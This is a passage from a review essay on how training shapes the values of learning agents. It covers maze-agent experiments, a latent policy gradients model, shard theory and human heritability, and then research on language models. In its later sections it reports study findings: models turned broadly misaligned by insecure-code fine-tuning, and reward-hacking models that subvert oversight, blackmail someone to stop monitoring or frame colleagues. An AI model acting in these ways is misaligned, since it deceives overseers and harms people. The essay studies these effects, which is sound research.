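Some features were more salient than others, meaning that agents' preferences for them carried over more strongly to new objects. Shapes were generally more salient than colours. The cross was the most salient feature and black the least, perhaps because the maze walls are black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red lozenge preferred red objects to lozenges. Training on one feature could also strengthen or weaken an agent's preference for another.

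Agents retained preferences from early goals after training switched to a new goal. An agent trained on a blue lozenge and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and lozenges, although neither had earned any reward in the second stage. On average, agents preferred features that appeared only in their first goal much more strongly than comparable agents that had never trained on those features. Agents trained on a greater number of different features also pursued more of the test objects.

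When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and inhibited its learning to value the new one. An agent trained on a red lozenge and then a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. This is probably because an agent that already heads for red things can reach a red cross without learning anything about crosses. The learning curves fit this explanation. Many agents' rewards dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but some agents' rewards didn't drop, because the new goal contained a feature they already pursued.

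As a result, the order of the stages could matter a lot. When the two goals shared a feature, agents often valued the cross shape much less if it was part of the second goal than if it was part of the first. Swapping the order made no strong difference when the goals had nothing in common.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to turn these patterns into a forecast. It simulates how training would change ten numbers, the latent variables $w$, instead of training a network with 4.8 million parameters.

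The method describes each object by ten features, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. Its feature vector $\phi$ has a 1 for the object's colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. The value of the object to the agent is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where the saliency matrix $S$ controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much of the effect spills over to other features. If an agent meets two objects with values $v_a$ and $v_b$, the predicted chances of reaching the first, the second or neither are in the proportion $e^{v_a} : e^{v_b} : 1$.

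A training stage with goal $g$ becomes a short calculation. Starting from the current $w$, the program takes 100 small steps that increase

$$J = p + \tau\, h(p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v_g}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of reaching the goal and $h(p)$ is the entropy, which is greatest when $p$ is one half. The entropy term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and $\tau$ sets how strongly it does so. The gradient is

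$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v_g)\, p\,(1-p)\, S^{T}\phi_g$$

so $w$ moves only in the direction $S^T\phi_g$, and it stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. If a stage runs to that point, the result is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot S w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g\rVert^2}\; S^{T}\phi_g$$

The numerator is the shortfall, or how much more value the goal needs. All the settings of $w$ that give the goal a value of exactly $1/\tau$ form a flat surface, and the stage projects $w$ onto it, meaning it moves $w$ to the nearest point on the surface. The next stage starts from there and projects onto the surface for its own goal. Early training matters in this model because it changes the shortfall that later training has to make up.

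The arithmetic is easy if $S$ is the identity matrix, because each feature then has its own weight and all the weights learn at the same rate. Let $w$ start at zero and $1/\tau$ be 4. Every goal has two features, so $\lVert S^T\phi_g\rVert^2$ is 2, and the weight of each feature in the goal increases by half the shortfall.

The first goal, a red cross, has a value of 0, so the shortfall is 4, and red and cross each gain 2. The second goal, a red ring, already has a value of 2 from its red colour, so the shortfall is 2, and red and ring each gain 1.

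| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

This reproduces several effects seen in the real agents. The cross's value stays at 2 through the second stage (persistence), while the value of red, the shared feature, rises from 2 to 3. The ring's value reaches only 1 when it comes second, compared with 2 when an agent trains on the red ring alone (inhibition). The same values produce the order effect. An agent trained on the red cross first and the red ring second, then given a choice between a blue cross and a blue ring, should reach the cross about 67% of the time and the ring 24%, even though its most recent goal was a ring. Reversing the stages swaps the two percentages.

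If the goals share no features, such as a blue lozenge and a red cross, all four features end at 2 in either order. This agrees with the weak order effects that Brown and Young found in such cases. With an identity matrix, the model treats all features alike and keeps them separate, so it cannot reproduce salience or spillover between features.

The fitted matrix captures salience much better. Its entries imply that an agent starting from zero and trained on a red cross places 67% of the goal's value on the cross shape and 33% on red. An agent trained on a red lozenge instead places 56% on red and 44% on the shape. This matches the difference between the two real agents. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so a fully trained agent in the model reaches its goal about 81% of the time.

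### How well the training history predicts choices

For this part of the study, Brown and Young trained another 190 agents, bringing the total to 298, in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that brought no reward. They fitted a single set of 57 numbers to all 298 agents, namely the 55 adjustable entries of $S$, the value of $\tau$ and a common starting value for $w$. They also fitted variants of the model with parts left out. The loss in the table measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the real ones, so lower is better.

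| Model | Loss, fitted to all agents | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Considers only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

No model that adds up the values of separate features could get the loss below 0.125, even if fitted directly to each agent's behaviour. The full model therefore achieves about 89% of the possible improvement over equal probabilities, using only each agent's training history. Holding out a quarter of the pipelines barely changed its loss (0.153), so it has not simply memorised the data. The second column is a harder test because the model had to predict the effect of a second training stage without being fitted to any examples of one.

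The accuracy in the last column includes credit for predicting how often an agent reaches either object at all. When Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither, the full model predicted the preferred object 79.0% of the time. This figure better measures how well the training history predicts an agent's preferences.

Using the whole training history clearly improves predictions, since the model that considers only the last goal does much worse. The order of the stages adds little. Ignoring it raises the loss by only 0.002 when the models fit all the agents, and in the held-out test the difference was smaller than the standard error of either model. This is consistent with the strong order effects in particular cases, because those appeared when the two goals had exactly one feature in common. Only 40 of the 96 agents trained in two stages without distractors had such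 goals, and agents trained in one stage have no order. Brown and Young add that their model may not yet capture the order effects fully. The small average effect is therefore not evidence that order is harmless for a developer whose two goals share a feature.

The study trained each pipeline with only one seed. Brown and Young argue that the large number of similar pipelines serves a similar purpose to repeated seeds. This argument is partly convincing, because a rule based on the training history could not have predicted the agents' preferences so well if chance had determined most of them. But the remaining errors could come from chance or from a flaw in the rule, and the two cannot be told apart without repeated seeds. The study also could not have detected rare outliers like the one maze agent in 512 that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

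All the agents used the same type of network and the same algorithm, PPO, in the same kind of maze. The preference for shape over colour is a known tendency of convolutional networks, so another architecture would probably need a different $S$. Brown and Young also mention research suggesting that much longer training might weaken the influence of salience and early goals.

The assumption that values add up across features may also fail elsewhere. For example, it would not hold for an agent that wanted red crosses but had no interest in other red things or other crosses. Even the mazes provide slight evidence of this. A version of the model with no spillover between features had a loss of 0.177, which fell to 0.161 when the model could assign extra value to particular combinations of features.

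### Running the rule backwards

Brown and Young tested their rule only in the forward direction, from training to values. But the projection formula is simple enough that a designer might also use it in reverse, to choose training that produces the values they want. For example, a designer who wants an agent that seeks crosses of any colour could train it on a red cross, then a blue cross, then a black cross. With the same simplified settings as before, the shortfalls are 4, 2 and 1, so the value of the cross shape rises from 2 to 3 to 3.5, while red stays at 2, blue at 1 and black at 0.5. The agent would value a green cross, which it has never seen, at 3.5.

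This small example follows Turner's argument for the diamond value. The feature present at every reward gains the most value, and once it is strong, later goals add little of their own. But the example also illustrates Soares's worry. Red gains a value of 2 by accident in the first stage and keeps it through the later ones, so an agent that finds a red ring and no cross should still go to the ring about 88% of the time.

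A distractor helps prevent the problem. If the maze contains a red ring as well as the red cross, the model's first update (from a zero start) raises cross twice as much as red and lowers ring. Turner's swapped objects would serve the same purpose in his curriculum. However, the designer has to know which unwanted features to guard against, and the mazes have only ten features to consider.

The result for the three-stage curriculum is a prediction from the simplified formula, because the experiments stopped at two stages. An experimenter could test it with only a few dozen agents. The later steps of the diamond curriculum are much harder to test this way, because a maze agent has no concept of its own training and never reflects on what it wants.

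## What human value formation shows

Unlike maze agents, people reflect on what they want, and most of them go on caring about their friends and families afterwards. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who started shard theory, therefore look to human beings for evidence about how learning can give an intelligent agent its values. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People acquire their values by learning during their lifetimes, and the innate rewards that guide this learning are crude.
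2. Most people come to care about others, although their genes and upbringings differ.
3. Learning from crude rewards can therefore form values reliably.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, illustrates the first premise with friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system activates. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough repetitions, the person develops a lasting tendency to seek the friend's company, although no gene refers to that friend.

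In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope uses an analogy about paintings to explain why he would copy this process. A photograph reproduces a painting's visible surface more exactly than a human copyist can, but the copyist also reproduces some of the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint, even if nobody thought to ask for them. Pope worries most about the aspects of human values that nobody has thought to specify, and he expects a process like the one that produced them to have the best chance of reproducing them. The analogy helps only if developers can copy the parts of the process that matter, which may include the innate rewards.

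### How simple the innate rewards are

Pope and Turner describe the innate part as "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry", mainly because genes cannot easily refer to something a person has yet to learn. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, uses the fear of death as an example in a comment on *The heritability of human values*, a 2022 essay by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller. Thinking about death involves certain neurons in the temporal lobe, but probably different ones in different people, and a young child may have no concept of death. Genes therefore cannot simply connect a fixed set of "death" neurons to the circuits for fear. If people have an inborn fear of death, it must arise less directly, probably with the help of learning.

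Miller objects that the same reasoning would rule out hearts and retinas, because the genome never scans a finished organ either. Pope replies that his argument concerns the narrower problem of how a fixed circuit can find a concept inside a learned model of the world. This reply seems right, since a heart grows in the same place in every body and a learned concept does not. But it doesn't show that the innate rewards are simple, because a circuit could respond to many signals from the senses and the body without finding any learned concept.

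Byrnes would not call the innate reward circuitry crude. He roughly guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. An adult may like a brand of chocolate, a particular river, a neighbour and thousands of other things, without having a separate gene for each. On these figures, the rewards are much simpler than the values they help to produce, which is enough to support the first premise. But the rewards are also far more complex than the one in CoinRun, so the human case gives no reason to expect human-like values from a reward that simple.

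### Miller's objection from heritability

Miller calls shard theory a relatively "blank slate" account, meaning that it leaves too little to the genes. His evidence is heritability, which Gamma and Liebrenz's *Rethinking heritability* describes as the proportion of a trait's total variance in a population that is genetic. Miller cites a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies that found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. Other work he cites found a heritability of about 40% for both the main personality traits and political values. Moral intuitions, religiosity and attitudes towards dishonesty are also heritable. Growing up in the same family typically had a negligible effect.

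Researchers arrive at such figures by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest model divides the variance into three shares: the added-up effects of single genes ($A$), the family environment that siblings have in common ($C$), and everything else, including luck and measurement error ($E$). The correlations between twins are then

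$$r_{\text{identical}} = A + C, \qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + C$$

so doubling the difference between the two correlations gives $A$. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.25, $A$ is 0.5, $C$ is 0 and $E$ is 0.5. According to *Heritability*, a longer essay by Byrnes, studies of adults in rich countries usually find roughly this pattern.

The method can overstate $A$. Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of twin studies, points out in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* that the method counts interactions between genes and the shared environment as heritability. Combinations of genes cause a similar problem. Fraternal twins share about half their genes but only about a quarter of the possible pairs, so they will be much less alike than identical twins in a trait that depends on pairs, and the model will attribute the gap to single genes. Byrnes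 thinks such combinations matter a great deal for personality and behaviour. The exact percentages are uncertain, but adoption studies avoid the problem with combinations and tend to find that the family has little effect on adult traits.

Miller adds that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and learning did the rest, heritability should fall as people age. It often rises instead. He cites a review that put the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood.

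### Byrnes's answer

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes accepts that personality is largely predictable from genes and holds that people learn their goals and preferences by reinforcement. Both can be true if people inherit different reward functions. Each person gradually settles into the ways of thinking and living that their reward function favours, so people with similar genes end up alike.

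Byrnes's reply to Miller gives the example of Alice, whose innate rewards would make her sympathetic to authoritarian ideas, but who never hears any during a sheltered childhood. As an adult, she meets more people and reads more widely, and such ideas appeal to her when she comes across them. Her genes therefore predict her politics better at forty than at ten, so Byrnes finds it unsurprising that heritability rises with age. Genes can also affect the learning algorithm itself. One commenter suggests that people inherit different levels of curiosity and different timetables for learning, which could have large effects later.

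Parents have little control over this process because they do not control the child's reward. Suppose a child enjoys defiant thoughts. In Byrnes's illustration, each such thought brings an immediate reward, perhaps 3,000 times a day. The parents may praise the child a few times a day, but they cannot see the thoughts they want to discourage. They may also praise a child who has merely avoided getting caught, and the child may not enjoy praise at all.

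Pope guesses that genes explain about half the variance in a typical trait, including values, and says that shard theory does not strongly predict any particular level of heritability. Miller's figures are therefore compatible with the first premise. They are evidence against a version of the theory in which everyone has the same innate rewards and upbringing explains the differences in people's values.

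If Byrnes is right, human values are also less path dependent than shard theorists claim. He contrasts a child who learns habits and gets stuck with them with one who keeps learning throughout life, and thinks the second usually describes people better. People try out many ways of behaving as they move house, change jobs and fall in love. An adult with 200,000 hours of experience has certainly tried being dishonest, and has either found it appealing or dropped it.

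Early experience has more lasting effects when people may never try the alternatives for themselves. A child who grows up in a small town in Indiana is much more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult, because most people never consider living there. Regional accents also persist, and siblings, whether adoptive or biological, tend to share a religious affiliation and a political party, though not a general ideology. Exploration seems to matter here much as it does for trained agents. A commenter on Byrnes's essay warns that exploring every possibility may take more than a lifetime, so some early influences could become permanent even in people who never stop learning.

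### Heritability depends on the population

Heritability describes differences within one population, so it depends on that population, just as robustness depends on the perturbation distribution. In Byrnes's example, aliens kill half of all Americans at random with a death ray. The heritability of lifespan falls sharply, although nobody's genes have changed, because most of the variation now comes from the ray.

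The same thing can happen to a value. In an invented population, each person's generosity score starts at 50. Half the people have a version of a gene that adds 2 points, and the other half have a version that subtracts 2. Independently of the gene, upbringing in a uniform environment adds 1 point for half the people and subtracts 1 for the other half. In a varied environment, upbringing adds or subtracts 4 points instead.

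| | Uniform environment | Varied environment |
|---|---|---|
| Possible scores, all equally common | 47, 49, 51, 53 | 44, 48, 52, 56 |
| Variance due to genes | 4 | 4 |
| Variance due to upbringing | 1 | 16 |
| Heritability | 4/5 = 80% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Share of people scoring at least 46 | 100% | 75% |

The gene makes the same difference in both environments, but heritability falls from 80% to 20%. If a score of at least 46 counts as success, the robustness of value formation also falls, from 100% to 75%.

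One figure can change without the other. If everyone's score dropped by 20 points, nobody would reach 46, but heritability would stay the same because the differences between people would not change. American attitudes to same-sex marriage changed greatly within a generation, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause, and twin studies done beforehand could not have ruled out that shift.

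High heritability doesn't show how genes have their effect either. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that starves, bullies and neglects children with red hair. Genes for red hair would then predict low scores on intelligence tests, even though they have no direct effect on the brain.

The comparison between identical twins may be the most useful part of the twin evidence for someone designing an agent. Identical twins have the same genes and usually the same home, much like two training runs that share a design. Yet in the typical pattern above, genes and shared home leave about half of the variance in adult traits unexplained. Some of this is measurement error. The rest includes biological randomness and chance events, such as one twin meeting a friend who later introduces them to their spouse.

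### Canalisation

The second premise concerns what most people have in common, so measuring their differences cannot show whether it is true. A more useful idea is canalisation, which the biologist Conrad Waddington introduced in the 1940s. Development is canalised if it reaches the same outcome despite genetic or environmental disturbances. Waddington pictured a ball rolling down a valley. After a small push up the side, the ball rolls back and ends at the same place, but a large enough push sends it over the ridge into another valley.

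Having two arms is strongly canalised. Genes clearly cause people to develop two arms, but the heritability of the number of arms is low, because nearly everyone has two and most exceptions are probably due to accidents. If caring about other people is similarly canalised, the evidence will be that few people fail to develop it across a wide range of genes and childhoods. The heritability of the small remaining differences could be high or low.

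There is some evidence that human values are robust to differences in upbringing. Most people in every society form attachments to family and friends, and adoption studies suggest that ordinary differences between homes have little effect on adult personality. But these studies mostly cover common styles of middle-class child-rearing in rich countries, and they measure personality more often than concern for others. Byrnes excludes extreme neglect, citing the lifelong effects on children who grow up malnourished or without human contact.

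How well the second premise holds also depends on the target set. Concern for one's own children is widespread, but concern for strangers is less reliable, and people differ widely in how much they care about animals. A developer who wants an agent to care about beings much weaker than itself would therefore have to aim for a value that varies more from person to person.

### People who lack empathy

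A common estimate is that about 1% of adults have psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness and a lack of remorse, though the figure varies with the test and the cut-off. This suggests that human value formation fails in about one in a hundred cases, if success only requires that a person feel some concern for others. A stricter standard would give a higher failure rate, because many people who feel empathy still treat outsiders cruelly.

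This is a low failure rate for a learning process, but its importance depends on how many agents there are and how much each one can do. In a group of 100 unrelated people, the chance that at least one belongs to this 1% is about 63%, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. The others can usually limit the harm. A developer who trains a single agent with the same failure rate has a 99% chance of success, but if that agent is defective and the developer runs a million copies, they all have the same defect.

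Defenders of the human analogy are also optimistic because people vary in how caring they are. Picking the most caring person out of about a thousand takes only ten bits of selection, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If so little selection makes a visible difference, a training process that optimised the same factors much harder might produce agents that care far more reliably than people. This argument assumes that developers can measure care accurately, and that strong optimisation would keep improving it instead of producing agents that are good at appearing to care.

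### From people to machines

Human genes and childhoods vary within a narrow range, and evolution has already filtered the genes. Suppose that 1,000 different innate reward systems once arose, and only 50 of them led parents to care for their children. If the children of parents with the other 950 systems died, someone who studied the survivors would find that every reward system led to care. But a system picked at random from the original 1,000 would do so only 5% of the time.

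A developer may work mostly outside the human range. Imagine that 5% of the designs a developer might use are similar enough to human beings to share their 99% success rate, and that nothing is known about the rest. The robustness of value formation over all the designs then satisfies

$$0.05 \times 0.99 \;\le\; \rho \;\le\; 0.05 \times 0.99 + 0.95$$

which only puts it somewhere between about 5% and nearly 100%. The human evidence becomes more informative as the overlap grows, but even a perfect human record would give no guarantee for designs that have little in common with people.

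The environment matters as well as the reward. Miller cites an argument by the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that the genome leaves out anything a child's surroundings reliably supply. Genes need not specify everything about gravity, because every child will see things fall. Care for others could work the same way. If it depends on years of helplessness, devoted adults or playmates of similar strength, an agent with a perfect copy of the human reward system might not develop it without those experiences.

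Some decent behaviour also depends on circumstances that last into adulthood. *Alignment is social* describes the fundamental alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that AI systems remain free of the social norms and institutions that constrain people. Someone who behaves well to avoid punishment by neighbours or courts may not have the values that the second premise attributes to most people. An agent like this person could behave quite differently if it became too powerful to punish.

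Some of the differences favour developers. A parent cannot choose a child's innate rewards, whereas a developer writes the reward function and can retrain an agent from the beginning. Developers also have some tools for examining what happens inside a network, and parents have no comparable way to observe a child's thoughts. Byrnes thinks that a developer who had perfect insight into an agent's thoughts, and rewarded it exactly when they were the intended ones, would eventually get an aligned agent. Present tools are nowhere near good enough to provide that insight.

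Supporters of the human analogy reply that they are looking for a mechanism, not claiming a guarantee. No bird can lift a tonne, but aircraft using the same aerodynamic principles can. Similarly, they argue, researchers could work out why some people come to care about animals or strangers, then use a version of that process that works better than it does in people. Pope thinks the process will carry over because brains and language models learn in similar ways. He says in the AXRP interview that both get most of their abilities from predicting what comes next, and that a relatively small amount of reinforcement then directs those abilities.

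The reply is fair, and it reduces Turner and Pope's conclusion to a much weaker one, that at least one kind of learning, with one family of reward functions and one kind of childhood, usually produces agents that care about others. Pope compares how brains and language models learn, but the two could learn in the same way from completely different rewards. Byrnes considers even the innate reward that could make a child enjoy defiant thoughts to be unknown to science. Until researchers can describe the rewards that lead people to care about one another, they cannot test which of those rewards a developer could change or leave out.

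## Which design choices change the values that form

A developer can train an agent twice, change one thing the second time, and compare the results. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the levels was enough to change the agents' goal, and in the mazes, reversing the order of two training stages could change which shape an agent preferred. Since 2025, researchers have run many such comparisons on language models, varying the examples a model imitates, the loopholes in its reward, the instructions that accompany its training, and the written principles that developers want it to adopt.

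Most of these experiments measure misalignment, meaning harmful, deceptive or power-seeking behaviour that an ordinary developer would not want. More of them use supervised fine-tuning than reinforcement learning, and some effects appear under only one of the two methods.

### Narrow training data

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without telling the user about the flaws. The model then began to praise Nazis, lie and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They named this effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

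*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard test questions.

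In the teaching control, the model learned to write the same insecure code as before and only the stated purpose was different, so insecure code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that a helpful assistant might well write insecure code for a teacher, whereas hiding flaws in someone's program implies malicious intent. Training on hidden flaws would then make the model more likely to behave like a malicious assistant in other ways too.

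Training data does not seem to need harmful content to make a model misaligned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, while one trained on popular tastes did not.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmful examples behaved worse on test prompts that were closer to those examples. This held in all twelve settings tested, with distance measured from the network's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that similarity of task affected the spread of misalignment more than similarity of topic did. Models trained on harmful tutoring remained harmful as tutors in other subjects,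 but changing the task sharply reduced the effect.

### Variation between models and seeds

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained the open models on secure and on insecure code, generally with two random seeds, and asked them to complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model scored each completion from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the average score was after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

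| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

GPT-4o became misaligned again, but Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only 2 of the 12 open models become misaligned consistently. Three others showed a significant effect with one seed but not the other, and the remaining seven, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, showed no significant effect. Significance depends on how much the scores vary as well as on the size of the difference, so DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's difference of 1.34 was not significant, while Qwen3-30B-Base's difference of 1.00 was.

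Larger models were generally more susceptible. Across the 13 models, the correlation between size and the drop in score was 0.67, so size accounts for a little under half of the variation. Training data also matters, so a developer cannot rely on a small model being safe. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but gave them about 42% of the time after training on harmful medical advice.

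They also found that models learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with significant misalignment, a saved version from earlier in training had at least 90% of the final coding skill and no significant misalignment. Stopping training early could therefore preserve most of the skill, but some misalignment may remain, because a difference too small to reach significance may still be real. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment usually rose steadily as the training error fell and that the learning schedule had little effect. This suggests that misalignment develops gradually, without a safe period first. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

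The apparent size of the effect also depends on the data, the questions and the scoring. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. After the researchers normalised the data while preserving its meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models across thirteen datasets and found that fine-tuning made all of them less coherent. Where coherence fell sharply, the misalignment rate was based on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the misalignment rate in the original study was 20% on eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards and 6% on the 48 they had registered in advance.

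### Exploitable rewards

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, includes making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Developers seldom want to reward this, but they do whenever they train on tasks with imperfect checks.

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to reward hack changes a model more broadly. They told the model about some possible hacks, either in its instructions or through synthetic documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to hack also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and try to subvert oversight.

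Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B. Their environment contained 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution could fail while a hack passed. They trained comparison models in a version with every loophole closed. They did five runs in each condition and measured misalignment with simulated conversations and two workplace scenarios. In one scenario, the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, and in the other, it could frame a human colleague for misconduct to expand its own role.

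In the runs where models learned to hack, they were hacking on nearly every problem by the end, and their misalignment scores rose as hacking became more common. Scores did not rise in the other runs, and closing the loopholes also kept misalignment low. This is good evidence that, in this setting, the broader change came from learning to hack and not from reinforcement learning in general.

The effect was less consistent in other models. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). When the instructions described the hacks, all four models learned to use them in most runs, but broad misalignment varied. The most misaligned runs in this setting averaged 4.0% to 6.4% misalignment across six tests,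 and most of the increase came from the same two kinds of workplace scenario.

When the knowledge came from synthetic documents instead, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Two seeds of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of trials. The comparison model, trained without loopholes, had also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so it is harder to tell how much of the increase came from hacking. Golechha and colleagues also accidentally ran a version that combined the documents with the instructions. Misalignment rose significantly in three of the models and fell significantly in the largest GPT-OSS model.

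Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found almost no broad misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and the larger GPT-OSS model on many kinds of coding task with varied loopholes, without telling the models about any hacks beforehand. Both models learned to hack, including on some unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed near zero, except on the monitoring scenario, which Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training.

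Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that the choice of models explains this, because both models became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that the varied tasks taught separate tricks, whereas a few hacks that always work might teach a model to see itself more generally as a cheater. Synthetic documents could do the same by presenting reward hacking as a single trait. Yudelson and Ivanov also accept that their training may have been too weak or included too few seeds. One commenter reports knowing of several unpublished attempts to produce broad misalignment by reinforcement learning that failed. If that is right, the published studies overstate how often it occurs.

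### Inoculation prompting

If a stated purpose can prevent emergent misalignment, developers can add one deliberately. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that requests or permits an unwanted behaviour, then remove it when they deploy the model. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary training, the model learned both habits. When each training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

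They then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the data on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. In all three cases, broad misalignment fell substantially, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour. An instruction that described the hidden coding errors also reduced misalignment, but a similarly worded one that did not mention them did not.

The proposed explanation is that an instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general tendencies. A small invented model shows how this might work. Let the probability of a bad behaviour be

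$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u+c)}}$$

where $u$ is the model's general tendency and $c$ is the effect of the instruction, which is zero when the instruction is absent. Let $u$ start at −3, so the behaviour has a probability of about 5%. An instruction with $c = 6$ raises the probability to about 95%. Each training example increases $u$ in proportion to $1-p$, so the first step without the instruction is about twenty times as large as the first step with it.

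Suppose training continues until the probability of bad behavior reaches 99%, which requires $u + c$ to be about 4.6. If the model trains without the instruction, $u$ alone has to reach 4.6, and the model then behaves badly 99% of the time in every context. If it trains with the instruction, the sum only has to rise from 3 to 4.6. If $u$ and $c$ share this increase equally, $u$ ends at −2.2, and the model behaves badly only 10% of the time when the instruction is removed.

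Two findings support this kind of explanation. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction based on a made-up fact worked only after the model had learned that fact. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, showed in a toy setting that how strongly an instruction brings out a trait before training predicts the instruction's effect during training. If the instruction brought out more of the trait than the training rewarded, training could push the trait below its original level.

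The technique has also worked in reinforcement learning, where the model is still rewarded for hacking but is told that hacking is allowed. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models given permission still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never hacked. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit. In their experiment, an instruction to hack produced the highest average misalignment, although they agreed in a comment that low rates and wide error bars make this result hard to interpret. Yudelson and Ivanov did the reverse, telling a model during training that reward hacking was terrible and evil. The model soon resumed hacking but showed no broad misalignment.

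Jose and Stastny also tested whether the permission could be given in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged in a debate. But after reinforcement learning, all four runs with the documents were more misaligned than any of the five without them, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. This result is unlikely to be due to chance, since the four highest scores would all fall in the document group only 1 time in 126 if the documents had no effect.

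The documents did succeed in linking reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. The base model had no such link, but models that trained on these documents and learned to hack also became more consequentialist. Jose and Stastny therefore think that synthetic documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as the link between cheating and malice that a model picks up in pretraining. They tested only one model in one environment, and training on more documents might give a different result.

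### Conditional misalignment

Dubiński and colleagues found that several remedies for emergent misalignment hide part of it. A model may behave well on standard tests but badly when a prompt resembles its training data, a pattern they call conditional misalignment.

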